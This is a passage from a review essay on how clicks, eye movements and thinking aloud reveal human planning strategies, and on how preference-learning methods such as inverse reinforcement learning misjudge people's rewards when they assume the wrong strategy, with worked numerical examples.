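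A more orderly search could move Payne's search index closer to +1 or −1, so Mouselab may make people seem to follow a textbook strategy more closely than they do. The difference in choices is more worrying, because it means the method can affect the decision as well as the record of how people reached it. Lohse and Johnson called for more research on how large the differences are and how much they matter.

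Unlike ordinary looking, Mouselab hides the values and makes people move their hand to see them. Franco-Watkins and Joseph Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, introduced a method that also hides the values but reveals each one when the person's gaze lands on it. The record is therefore as clear as in Mouselab, but looking takes only an eye movement.

Mouse records can also miss searching that people do with their eyes. In *Understanding Humans' Strategies in Maze Solving* (2013), people used a mouse to trace a path through on-screen mazes. They alternated between exploring with their eyes while the mouse stood still and using their eyes to guide the mouse along the path they had chosen, and almost never did both at once. Exploration took 15% to 25% of the solving time, and a record of mouse movements would show it only as a pause.

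### Planning with the eyes

The 2024 eye-tracking study by Callaway and colleagues applied the idea of gaze-dependent values to planning. Callaway had helped develop Mouselab-MDP, but he and his co-authors called click tasks "heavy-handed" and thought they probably lead people to plan differently than they would in the real world.

The screen showed 11 places in a circle, connected by arrows. Each place had arrows leading to two further places or to none, and the longest route took three to five moves. Each place was worth −8, −4, −2, −1, +1, +2, +4 or +8 points, and its number appeared only while the person looked at it. The arrows and numbers changed on every trial, so people couldn't rely on what had worked before. The order of the places around the circle was random, so two places next to each other on the screen could be far apart along the arrows. People had 15 seconds to plan and make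 all their moves.

The participants were 31 students at New York University, who each completed 100 trials. Callaway and colleagues excluded three of them because the eye tracker didn't work well enough. They also dropped 15 trials with faulty displays and 200 on which people ran out of time, leaving 28 people and 2,585 trials. Those 200 were about 7% of the 28 people's trials, and they may include some of the longest searches.

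People found the best route on 63% of trials. At each fork they made a correct move 84% of the time, compared with 53% by chance.

The researchers excluded from their search analysis looks that came immediately before a move to the same place, since people may have needed these only to guide the cursor. Before the first move, people looked at each place one step away 1.55 times on average, but at each place five steps away only 0.26 times. Of their gaze shifts, 38% went to a place directly after the one they had just looked at (a "child"), 17% to the alternative at the same fork (a "sibling"), and 12% back to the place before (the "parent"). All three kinds of shift were more common than expected by chance.

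Callaway and colleagues compared this pattern with two search methods from computer science. One was best-first search. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use. It simulates one complete route after another, always starting from the current position, and records the average total that follows each move. To choose a move for the next simulation, the standard version gives each move a score:

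$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{V}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here V̄_a is the average total after move a, n_a is the number of simulations that tried it, N is the number of simulations so far, and c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten simulations, going left has an average of 5 points from eight tries and going right has an average of 3 from two tries. With c = 5, left scores about 7.7 and right about 8.4, so the program tries right next even though left has the higher average. The bonus a move gets for being rarely tried shrinks each time the program tries it.

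The gaze records fit neither method fully:

| | Best-first search | Monte Carlo tree search | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look from one option to its sibling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Return often to places already seen | No | Yes | Yes, especially if they led to large rewards |
| Go back to the start of the tree for a new search | No | Yes | Yes, usually to a place one step away |
| Prefer places seen less often | Only if never seen | Yes, with every extra visit counting | Mostly only if never seen |

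People also departed from best-first search when deciding whether to continue along a route. Suppose Ana sees a +8 and then a −4 behind it. The route is still worth +4, so best-first search might well continue along it. People's decisions depended on the last value they had seen, but the researchers found no effect of earlier rewards on the route.

In the click experiments, best-first search predicted people's behaviour well when rewards had the same range everywhere, as they did in the eye-tracking study, and the numbers stayed on the screen. When the numbers disappear, people may lose track of the totals and respond to the latest number instead. However, the eye-tracking study had no group that clicked, so the time limit and the scrambled layout could also explain the difference.

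The results support limited versions of two shortcuts that researchers had inferred from choices, a depth limit and pruning. People became less likely to continue the further they had looked along a route, which is consistent with a depth limit. But the decline was gradual, even within individuals, whereas most models assume a fixed cutoff. Pruning was weak. If the reported coefficient is in log odds, seeing +8 instead of −8 raised the odds of continuing by only about a third. The effect was also roughly linear, with no special aversion to large losses.

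The loss of −8 was slightly more extreme relative to the other rewards than the loss of −140 in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, so the losses were large enough to trigger pruning. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may learn pruning as a habit when the rewards stay the same, as they did in that experiment.

### Do people care less about later rewards, or just not look at them?

The study also helps to separate impatience from a failure to look ahead, which choices alone couldn't do.

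Callaway and colleagues first estimated how strongly immediate and future rewards affected each move, using all the rewards on the map. The coefficients were 0.336 for immediate rewards and 0.192 for future ones, so future rewards counted 57% as much. When they repeated the analysis using only the rewards that the person had looked at, the coefficients were 0.462 and 0.435, so future rewards counted about 94% as much.

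Suppose that going left brings −1 now and +8 later, while going right brings +4 now and +1 later. Left is better, with a total of 7 points against 5. Someone who counts later rewards at 57% of their value will value left at about 3.6 and right at about 4.6, and go right. Someone who counts every point equally but looks only at the immediate rewards will see −1 and +4, and also go right. If the second person looks at later rewards on some trials and not on others, an analysis of their choices will show a partial discount even though they count every reward they see in full.

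Each trial lasted at most 15 seconds, so nobody had a good reason to be impatient. The result therefore shows how large an apparent discount can arise when people don't look far ahead. It also supports Sass and colleagues' assumption of no discounting when they estimated planning depth, at least for tasks as short as theirs.

However, people chose where to look, so this does not prove that missing information caused the whole discount. They may have looked further along routes they were already inclined to take. Callaway and colleagues found that the more often people had looked at a place, the more likely they were to move to it, even if it was worth −8. This is hard to explain if people look again to weigh up a reward more carefully, because further looks at a loss should then put them off. The researchers suggest that people looked repeatedly to find their way around the map.

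### Does gaze show planning or only information-seeking?

A sceptic could say that the students looked at the numbers because they needed to read them, and planned at other moments. Callaway and colleagues reply that people often look things up while they plan, for example on maps, in calendars and on game boards. This is convincing for tasks where the information is in front of people. They add that most eye-tracking research on one-off choices also assumes that people think about what they are looking at, but this only shows that the assumption is common.

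Better evidence comes from cases where people look at something that can't give them new information. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, participants wearing a virtual-reality headset steered through mazes to a banana. The banana vanished 0.2 seconds after they looked at it, so they had to remember where it had been. They kept looking at the empty spot, both before setting off and on the way. Their eyes also swept rapidly along the route they then took, more often in complicated mazes. Looking at the empty spot can't have revealed anything about the banana, though it may have helped people remember its position. The sweeps are more ambiguous, because people could also have been checking the route for walls.

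In *Planning By Active Sensing*, Lakshminarasimhan, Zhu and Angelaki based a planning algorithm on the order in which people moved their eyes before setting off through similar mazes. In *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task*, Li, Watters and colleagues (2023) compared neural networks that produced eye movements for different purposes. The network that best predicted people's gaze had learned to simulate an object travelling through the maze, rather than to solve the maze as efficiently as possible. This supports the idea that people's eyes follow an imagined movement.

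Researchers have also used gaze to check strategies they had inferred in other ways. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes a small group who did a maze task in the laboratory after others had done it online. Early in a trial, their eyes moved to the left or right side, as if they were first choosing a side, and later sometimes moved to the other side, as if reconsidering. Both movements matched the strategies the researchers had proposed.

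But some looks have little to do with planning. In *Informational entropy thresholds as a physical mechanism to explain power-law time distributions* (2021), people moved through networks drawn as a rectangular grid or a circle. On the grid, they spent much of the time looking at places only a few moves away. On the circles, especially a scrambled one, they often looked at places many moves away. The researchers attribute these looks to distraction by places that were close on the screen but not on the network, or to difficulty finding the next places. Callaway and colleagues also used a scrambled circle, so some of the jumps in their records may be failed attempts to find a place. Their layout prevents people from reading the tree at a glance, but it adds a visual search that most real maps don't require.

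### Looking first and moving later

Most planning experiments, including those with clicks, make people plan before they move. Eluchans and colleagues had suggested recording eye movements to find out how people adapt their planning to a problem. Eluchans and Pezzulo (2026) did this in *Problem difficulty and waiting time shape the level of detail*, using a similar task where people had to reach several targets on a grid. They varied whether people could start at once or had to wait, and how misleading each grid was, meaning how poorly a target's distance on the grid predicted when to visit it.

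On misleading grids, people looked for longer before moving, and their gaze covered more of the route they later took, but they still succeeded less often and made more corrections. When people could start at once, they set off before fully working out a plan. They then paused and backtracked more, but their eyes and cursor stayed more closely aligned as they moved. When they had to wait, their gaze beforehand followed the order of their later moves more closely on misleading grids.

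A compulsory planning phase can therefore also change how people plan. It can make them appear to plan whole routes in advance when they might otherwise have worked out part of the route as they went. People who start early do some of their planning later, so their gaze before the first move cannot show all of it.

*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026) used a fixed planning phase on a larger scale. In virtual reality, 34 people looked down on a landscape for 15 seconds, lost sight of it for five, and then had 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals. The map showed three or six places where the goals might be.

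People's eyes first made large, quick jumps. As the 15 seconds passed, the jumps became shorter, each look lasted longer, and people looked closer to the route they would later take. They looked at possible goals most often midway through the period. Gordon and colleagues conclude that people plan in a hierarchy, settling the main destinations first and then the details of the route. This would resemble the goal-setting that people show in the web of cash, but without any clicks.

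Gaze may instead have narrowed because people had finished planning and were memorising the route they had chosen. The map disappeared before they could move, so they had good reason to spend the last few seconds doing this.

Gordon and colleagues also report that the best predictors of gaze were bottlenecks, places where adding or removing an obstacle would greatly change the available routes. Two of their three bottleneck measures predicted gaze well, but the third did worse than simply marking the shortest paths to the goals. They estimated planning depth by checking whether a person's gaze best matched a route through one, two, three or four possible goals. Gaze matched the longest routes only slightly more often for the most successful third of people (30.1% of trials) than for the least successful third (26.7%).

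### Do people remember what they would have uncovered?

Memory offers a way to study planning without recording anything while people plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, used it to test the idea that people plan with a simplified version of a problem. In their mazes, this means ignoring obstacles that don't affect the route. They define the value of a simplified maze as

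$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here c is the set of obstacles the person takes into account, and π_c is the plan that would be best if those were the only obstacles. U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. If taking an obstacle into account saves four steps, including it is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If it saves none, including it is worth −1, so the person should ignore it.

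In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the model, they should include. In a later experiment, the obstacles disappeared after the first move, and 78 people had to say which of two positions had contained an obstacle. Some of the obstacles affected which route was best but lay far from it, so people wouldn't remember them just from passing by. The model predicted how accurately people remembered obstacles and how confident they were.

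Ho and colleagues then checked whether people would remember the same obstacles without planning. One control group saw the same pictures while waiting for a red dot to appear, and another followed a trail of crumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers.

Finally, they ran a version that works like Mouselab. The maze's obstacles started hidden, and people revealed them one at a time by hovering over them with the mouse. The same model predicted which obstacles people would reveal and how long they would hover over them.

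This agreement is encouraging for methods that make people uncover information, because the people who took the memory tests had seen the whole maze. But it is indirect, because the analysis compares each measure with the model, not with the other measure. Both could fit the model reasonably well and still disagree about particular obstacles. The memory tests may also have been reactive, because after the first maze people knew that questions about the obstacles would follow and may have studied obstacles they would otherwise have ignored.

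The layout of a maze on the screen also affects how people represent it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that people's representations were closer to the model's when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Adding a "spotlight" of visual attention to the model improved its predictions. People who hover to reveal obstacles one at a time never see them as a group, so hovering may remove part of how people normally decide what to ignore.

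### What thinking aloud adds and disturbs

Speech can reveal planning that happens entirely in someone's head. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (*Scaling up the think-aloud method*, 2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, a player might say, "5 plus 3 is 8, minus 2 is 6, times 4 is 24." Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud.

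The people who talked took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7 for those who didn't. They solved 49% of the problems and the others solved 53% of the same problems, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Talking didn't noticeably change which problems were hard. Across problems, the success rates of talkers and non-talkers correlated at 0.79, almost as strongly as those of two random groups of talkers (0.83).

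Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that thinking aloud may slow people down, but that there is no evidence it changes how hard one problem is relative to another. They cite a 2011 analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best of 94 studies, which found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. However, a 1989 study by Russo, Johnson and Stephens did find effects.

These comparisons use only results and timing, since people who don't talk leave no transcript. Two groups could find the same problems hard and still try the numbers in a different order. The groups may also not be fully comparable. The researchers discarded nearly a fifth of the talkers' trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant, and then all remaining trials from anyone who had lost at least half of theirs. They couldn't screen the other group this way. If less motivated talkers were more likely to stay silent, the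 screening would make talking seem to impair performance less than it does.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned the remaining 4,947 transcripts into search trees in under two hours for $74. The researchers estimated that people would have needed 816 hours. The model agreed with two human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, though newer models may do better.

The trees show that people worked backwards on only 9% of trials, by setting a subgoal such as "I have a 4, so I need to make 6 from the rest." When they set exactly one subgoal, they solved the problem 65% of the time, compared with 53% when they set none, but this pattern was weaker or absent when other language models coded the transcripts. The preference for searching forwards seen in some of the click experiments therefore isn't limited to clicking, although working backwards may be harder in arithmetic than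 on a map.

Speech also revealed a kind of failure that choices would not, as 47% of the people who failed problems that required division never mentioned trying it. Some of them may have considered division without saying so, and the trees can't represent general remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here."

### Clicks, gaze and speech compared

| | Clicks | Gaze | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
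| Captures | Which hidden values a person uncovers, and in what order | Fast search, including repeated looks at the same place | Steps and subgoals that need nothing on the screen |
| Misses | Comparisons between values already uncovered, and anything worked out before the first click | Thoughts about places the person isn't looking at | Steps that are too fast, too automatic or too hard to put into words |
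| Can mistake for planning | Clicks made out of habit or curiosity | Distraction, finding the way around the screen, memorising a route | Explanations that a person makes up while talking |
| Disturbs | Makes looking more expensive and remembering easier | Little if everything is visible, but hiding values or scrambling the map makes the task harder | Slows people down and may slightly reduce accuracy |

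Clicks and gaze are most informative about what a person did not consider. If a value stays hidden until someone looks at it, and they never look, it can't have influenced their choice. Looking at a value is weaker evidence that it did influence the choice, because people can look at a reward and then ignore it, forget it or use it only to find their way. With an ordinary map, where values aren't hidden, people may still have considered something they never looked at directly, because they noticed it from the corner of their eye or already knew it.

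## What does a preference learner get wrong when it assumes the wrong strategy?

A preference learner starts from what a person did and works back to what they want. In Bayesian form, the calculation is

$$P(R \mid b) \propto P(b \mid R, S)\,P(R)$$

Here b is the behaviour, R is a candidate reward function, P(R) is its prior probability, and S is the planning strategy that the learner assumes. The strategy enters only through the observation model, P(b | R, S). A learner that leaves S out still assumes a strategy, usually by treating people as if they had evaluated every option, as the Boltzmann-rational model does.

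In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out that people aren't rational in the way engineers like to assume. The paper explains that engineers like this assumption because, once they know what a rational person values, they can predict what that person will do in any new situation.

### One choice, two readings

Suppose Ben has to choose between two routes:

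| | Now | Later | Total if he cares about later outcomes | Total if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | +2 | −10 | −8 | +2 |
| Route B | −1 | +10 | +9 | −1 |

Ben takes route A. A learner considers two reward functions, one that gives later outcomes a weight of 1 and one that gives them a weight of 0, and treats them as equally likely beforehand. It uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 0.5. If it assumes that Ben planned both steps, the probabilities of his choice are

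$$P(A \mid \text{cares}) = \frac{e^{0.5(-8)}}{e^{0.5(-8)} + e^{0.5(9)}} \approx 0.0002$$

$$P(A \mid \text{does not care}) = \frac{e^{0.5(2)}}{e^{0.5(2)} + e^{0.5(-1)}} \approx 0.82$$

The second probability is about 4,000 times the first, so the learner becomes more than 99.9% certain that Ben doesn't care about later outcomes.

But suppose Ben looked only one step ahead and expected zero reward after that. He then compared +2 with −1, and he would choose route A with probability 0.82 whether or not he cares about later outcomes. His choice is therefore no evidence about whether he cares, and the odds should stay even.

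More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. If Ben makes the same choice again, the learner that assumes full planning raises its odds against his caring from 4,000 to 1 to about 16 million to 1. The mistake is much smaller if the learner allows some doubt about his strategy. With a 10% chance that Ben always looks only one step ahead, the probability that he cares is 9% after the first choice, instead of 0.02%, and it stays at 9% however often he repeats the choice.

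### Tests on simulated people

Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so researchers mostly test preference learners on simulated people, whose rewards they set themselves.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early example. It simulates people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat, who multiply the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). This discounting makes them change their minds as they walk. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth +10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth +2 on arrival and +6 one step later. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, the café looks better (1.19 against 0.90). At the door of the doughnut shop, when the café is two steps away, the doughnut looks much better (6 against 2.17). A "naive" person doesn't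 foresee this change, so they set off for the café and end up eating doughnuts, while a "sophisticated" person takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's reward function together with their type of planner, strength of discounting, level of noise and any false beliefs. It was given three episodes of someone who ate doughnuts twice and took the long way to the café once. The learner inferred a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café. A learner without this kind of discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the long detour as noise.

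Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% said the café was the preferred option. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The responses show that the learner's answer is a reasonable reading of the episodes, but they can't show that it is the right one because they are only other people's guesses.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured more directly how much a wrong assumption harms inference. They simulated people with several kinds of bias in 20 random decision problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and scored learners by the probability they gave to the true one. Learners that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. This was partly due to overconfidence, because Chan and colleagues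 fixed β at 10. A learner with β near zero would hardly have moved from its prior.

One of their examples has the same structure as Ben's choice. A person who looks at most four steps ahead on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational overrates the nearby reward, because a Boltzmann-rational person would walk to it only if it were nearly as good as the larger one.

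The learner doesn't need a perfect model to avoid these errors. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results by assuming the right kind of bias, even when they had its strength wrong. Treating a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse, also worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

They also found that a short-sighted person can reveal more about their rewards than a far-sighted one, provided that the learner knows how the person plans. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their rewards, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those rewards. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A learner that knew these drivers planned three steps ahead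 gave the true reward function a typical probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four.

### Can a program learn the strategy as well?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people on grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and trained a neural network to imitate how each kind plans. They then inferred the rewards and calculated how much a perfect planner would earn by pursuing them, as a percentage of the maximum:

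| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Short-sighted and noisy | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

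Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But the neural network was a poor planner, and in some cases its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned ones.

The version without known rewards also depended on a strong assumption, because Shah and colleagues first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted it. When they skipped that first step, the percentage fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. They had reason to expect a problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann had proved in 2018 that any behaviour fits any reward function if nothing is assumed about the planner. For example, a person who perfectly pursues a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly avoids its opposite.

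On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the failed version nevertheless predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that recovered the rewards well. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what someone wants.

### Why one noise level can't stand in for several strategies

Researchers often account for imperfect behaviour by lowering β until the model fits. This works if people make random mistakes, but not if some of them use a different strategy, because their choices then depart from the model in a consistent direction.

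Suppose 100 people choose between routes A and B, and all of them care fully about later outcomes. Seventy plan both steps and 30 look only one step ahead, all with β = 0.5. About 25% of the group will take route A. In a second problem, one route gives +2 now and the other gives −1, and both lead to zero later. Both strategies then produce the same choice probabilities, and 82% of the group takes the +2.

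A learner assumes that everyone plans both steps, and fits one β and one weight on later outcomes to the whole group. It estimates β = 0.5 from the second problem. It then has to set the weight on later outcomes to 0.26 to explain the 25% in the first problem. Together, these two values match both percentages exactly but don't describe anyone in the group.

The error shows up in a third problem, where one route gives +2 now and nothing later, and the other gives −1 now and +6 later. The second route is better for all 100 people, with a total of 5 points compared to 2. The learner values the second route at only 0.57, so it would recommend the first route to everyone. It also predicts that 33% of people will take the second route, when 63% do. The eye-tracking study by Callaway and colleagues found a similar distortion in real choices, where most of the apparent discount disappeared once the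 analysis left out rewards that people hadn't looked at.

If the learner instead keeps the weight at 1 and adjusts only β, it can fit the first problem with a β of about 0.07. But it then predicts that 55% will take the +2 in the second problem, where 82% do. If more than about 61 of the 100 people looked one step ahead, most of the group would take route A. No positive β can reproduce that majority, because the Boltzmann-rational model always makes the better option more likely.

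Horter and colleagues criticise the single noise level for the same reason and propose a separate β for each observation, so that the learner gives less weight to judgements that a bias has probably distorted. This would help with Ben only if the learner lowered β almost to zero. At β = 0.05, a tenth of the original value, his choice of route A would still reduce the probability that he cares about later outcomes from 50% to 36%.

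Another option is to put the mixture into the observation model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models playing games about shared resources. Leaving out a term for random lapses, the probability of a choice is

$$P(\text{choice}) = \omega\,P_{\text{one step}} + (1-\omega)\,P_{\text{all steps}}$$

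where ω is the probability of looking only one step ahead, and the other two terms are the probabilities of the choice under each way of planning. The learner estimates ω together with the preferences, and this predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. But Abels and colleagues warn that the explanations can trade off against each other. A small contribution to a shared pot may come from indifference to others, from discounting or from a failure to look ahead, and a larger model doesn't by itself determine which.

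One person can also mix strategies. In the web of cash, many people begin with a short-sighted strategy and later discover goal-setting. A learner that assumes full planning throughout would infer that they began to care about the future halfway through the experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods, even those that model people's mistakes, assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time.

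### When the wrong assumption does little harm

Different planning strategies often lead to the same choice. If route A gave +2 now and +10 later, and route B gave −1 now and −10 later, Ben would probably take A whether he looked one step ahead or two. A learner that wrongly assumed full planning would raise its probability that he cares about later outcomes from 50% to 55%, a trivial error. But such choices also reveal little about how much he cares.

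The assumed strategy need not match the person's at every step. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often worked for people who acted without noise because they eventually reached the best square, even if by a strange route, and knowing its location was enough to earn nearly the maximum reward. With the exact planner, assuming an optimal person recovered 96.1% of the maximum reward for naive people but 87.5% for short-sighted ones, who may never have seen the best square.

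A wrong noise level is also fairly harmless if it is the only mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it only rescales the reward. If the true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards half as large, but in the same order and proportions.

### Does a small error in the model stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition, they prove a more reassuring result:

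$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^*, \hat\pi\right]\right]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. On the right, KL measures how far the person's real choice probabilities π* are from the assumed ones π̂, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when the choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that once raising a reward has made an option less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the option more attractive again.

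This limits the damage from small errors, but assuming the wrong strategy is often a large error. If Ben cares about later outcomes and plans both steps with β = 0.4, and the learner assumes β = 0.5, the divergence for his choice is about 0.001. If he looks only one step ahead, the divergence is about 6.5.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights, then gave a learner a series of models that ranged from near-optimal flying to this imitation. The learner located the pad more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the series led directly to the right answer. Real research might improve a model on average while leaving it wrong in the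 places that matter for the inference. Pooling the flights also removed any differences in strategy between the players.

Other theoretical results are much less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this result to even the smallest errors in a wide class of models. This matters here because limited look-ahead and discounting can produce the same choices.

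A preference learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can make an enormous error about the reward. Suppose a route has an extra bonus of 9 on the first step and an extra penalty of 10 on the second. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel out (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0), so their behaviour can't reveal whether the extras exist. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same extras add 1 to the route's value. Extras of 900 and 1,000 would still cancel at 0.9 but add 100 at 0.8.

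Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the harm from a wrong discount factor grows at most in proportion to the error. Their result is compatible with the pessimistic ones because they assume that only one reward function fits the data, which rules out hidden extras of this kind. In their experiments, the learner had to find only one number, such as the value of a goal. I would trust their result where researchers already know the form of the reward, and the pessimistic results where the reward could be almost anything.

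### What recent studies add

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build on a model by Ho and colleagues in which people plan well but use a simplified version of the problem. In one example, a driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver who ignores the ice will drive straight over it, close to the parked cars. A learner that assumes the driver took the ice into account could conclude that the driver doesn't much mind crashing.

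Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with different tendencies to notice or ignore three kinds of object, and tried to infer those tendencies from 125 drives each. The inferences were most accurate for traffic cones, which matter little, and less accurate for parked cars, because the drivers in the model notice important objects anyway. The study shows that a learner can recover what drivers ignore when it is given their rewards. Inferring both at once is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe related work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

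Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from real people, 52 crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their learner fits one reward function for the group and several planners with different horizons, and lets the mixture of planners change from moment to moment. They compared it with a standard method that assumes people plan over all future steps:

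| | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted, standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted, varying horizon | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Correlation between the two methods' rewards | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between two runs of the varying-horizon method | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The new planning assumption clearly improved the predictions, but it changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same program did. The standard assumption may therefore do little harm in these tasks, but nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so both methods could be wrong in the same way. A program that imitated people without inferring any reward predicted their actions better than either method did.

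The short-horizon planners of Kim and colleagues each add a learned estimate of what lies beyond their horizon, whereas Ben counted everything beyond the first step as zero. If some participants planned as Ben did, neither method could represent them properly, and the similar rewards would not show that the learner had correctly inferred what those people wanted.

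## Can the information a person inspects help recover what they want?

A preference learner that sees only Ben's choice has to guess what he knew when he made it. A record of his clicks replaces part of that guess with data. If c is his series of clicks, a is his final choice and b is the belief state he had reached when he stopped clicking, the learner can calculate

$$P(R \mid c, a) \propto P(R)\;P(a \mid b, R)\;\sum_S P(c \mid S)\,P(S \mid R)$$

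The second term, P(a | b, R), is the probability of the choice for someone who wants R and knows only what is in b. This term is fairly well supported in Mouselab-MDP, because people nearly always took the best route given what they had uncovered. The sum is the probability of the clicks, and it combines the click model, P(c | S), with the probability that someone who wants R uses strategy S.

In the two-route example, Ben takes route A (+2 now, −10 later) over route B (−1 now, +10 later). Suppose all four rewards are hidden at first and he uncovers only the two immediate ones. His choice then provides no evidence about whether he cares about later outcomes. If people's strategies don't depend on what they want, his clicks provide no evidence either, and the learner should stay at 50%.

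But someone who doesn't care about later outcomes has little reason to look at them. Suppose such people skip the later rewards with probability 0.95, and people who do care skip them with probability 0.3. Ben's failure to look then favours "does not care" by 0.95 to 0.3, which makes it about 76% likely. The table shows the probability that he does care, for each combination of search and choice:

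| | Looked ahead | Did not look ahead | Clicks not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took route A | 0.3% | 24% | 23% |
| Took route B | 98.7% | 24% | 81% |

The last column is for a learner that knows how often each kind of person looks ahead but didn't see whether Ben did. If he takes route A without looking ahead, seeing his clicks would barely change this learner's belief, because someone who cares would hardly ever take route A after looking. The clicks matter much more if he takes route B without looking ahead. Without them, the learner would be 81% sure that he cares, even though he took the better route by luck.

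### When looking is tedious

Using 0.95 and 0.3 assumes that people skip the later rewards mainly because they don't care about them, but people also skip them because looking takes effort. Suppose that half of the people who care find clicking so tedious that they too skip the later rewards 95% of the time. After one trial on which Ben doesn't look ahead, the probability that he doesn't care is 60% instead of 76%.

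More trials may not settle whether Ben cares. If the learner ignores tedium and treats each trial as independent evidence, ten trials in which Ben doesn't look ahead raise the odds that he doesn't care to about 100,000 to 1. If it allows that some people consistently find looking ahead tedious, the probability that he doesn't care levels off at two thirds, however many trials it observes.

The order of someone's look-ups can sometimes distinguish the cost of looking from indifference to the outcome. Suppose that on her road trip, Ana has found +5 at the coast, knows nothing else, and counts the second night at w times its real value. If she values each look-up as if it were her last, looking up the hills is worth 1.25 to her and looking up the harbour is worth 3.75w. If she looks up the hills next and both look-ups cost the same, the cost cancels out of the comparison, and w must be below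 1/3.

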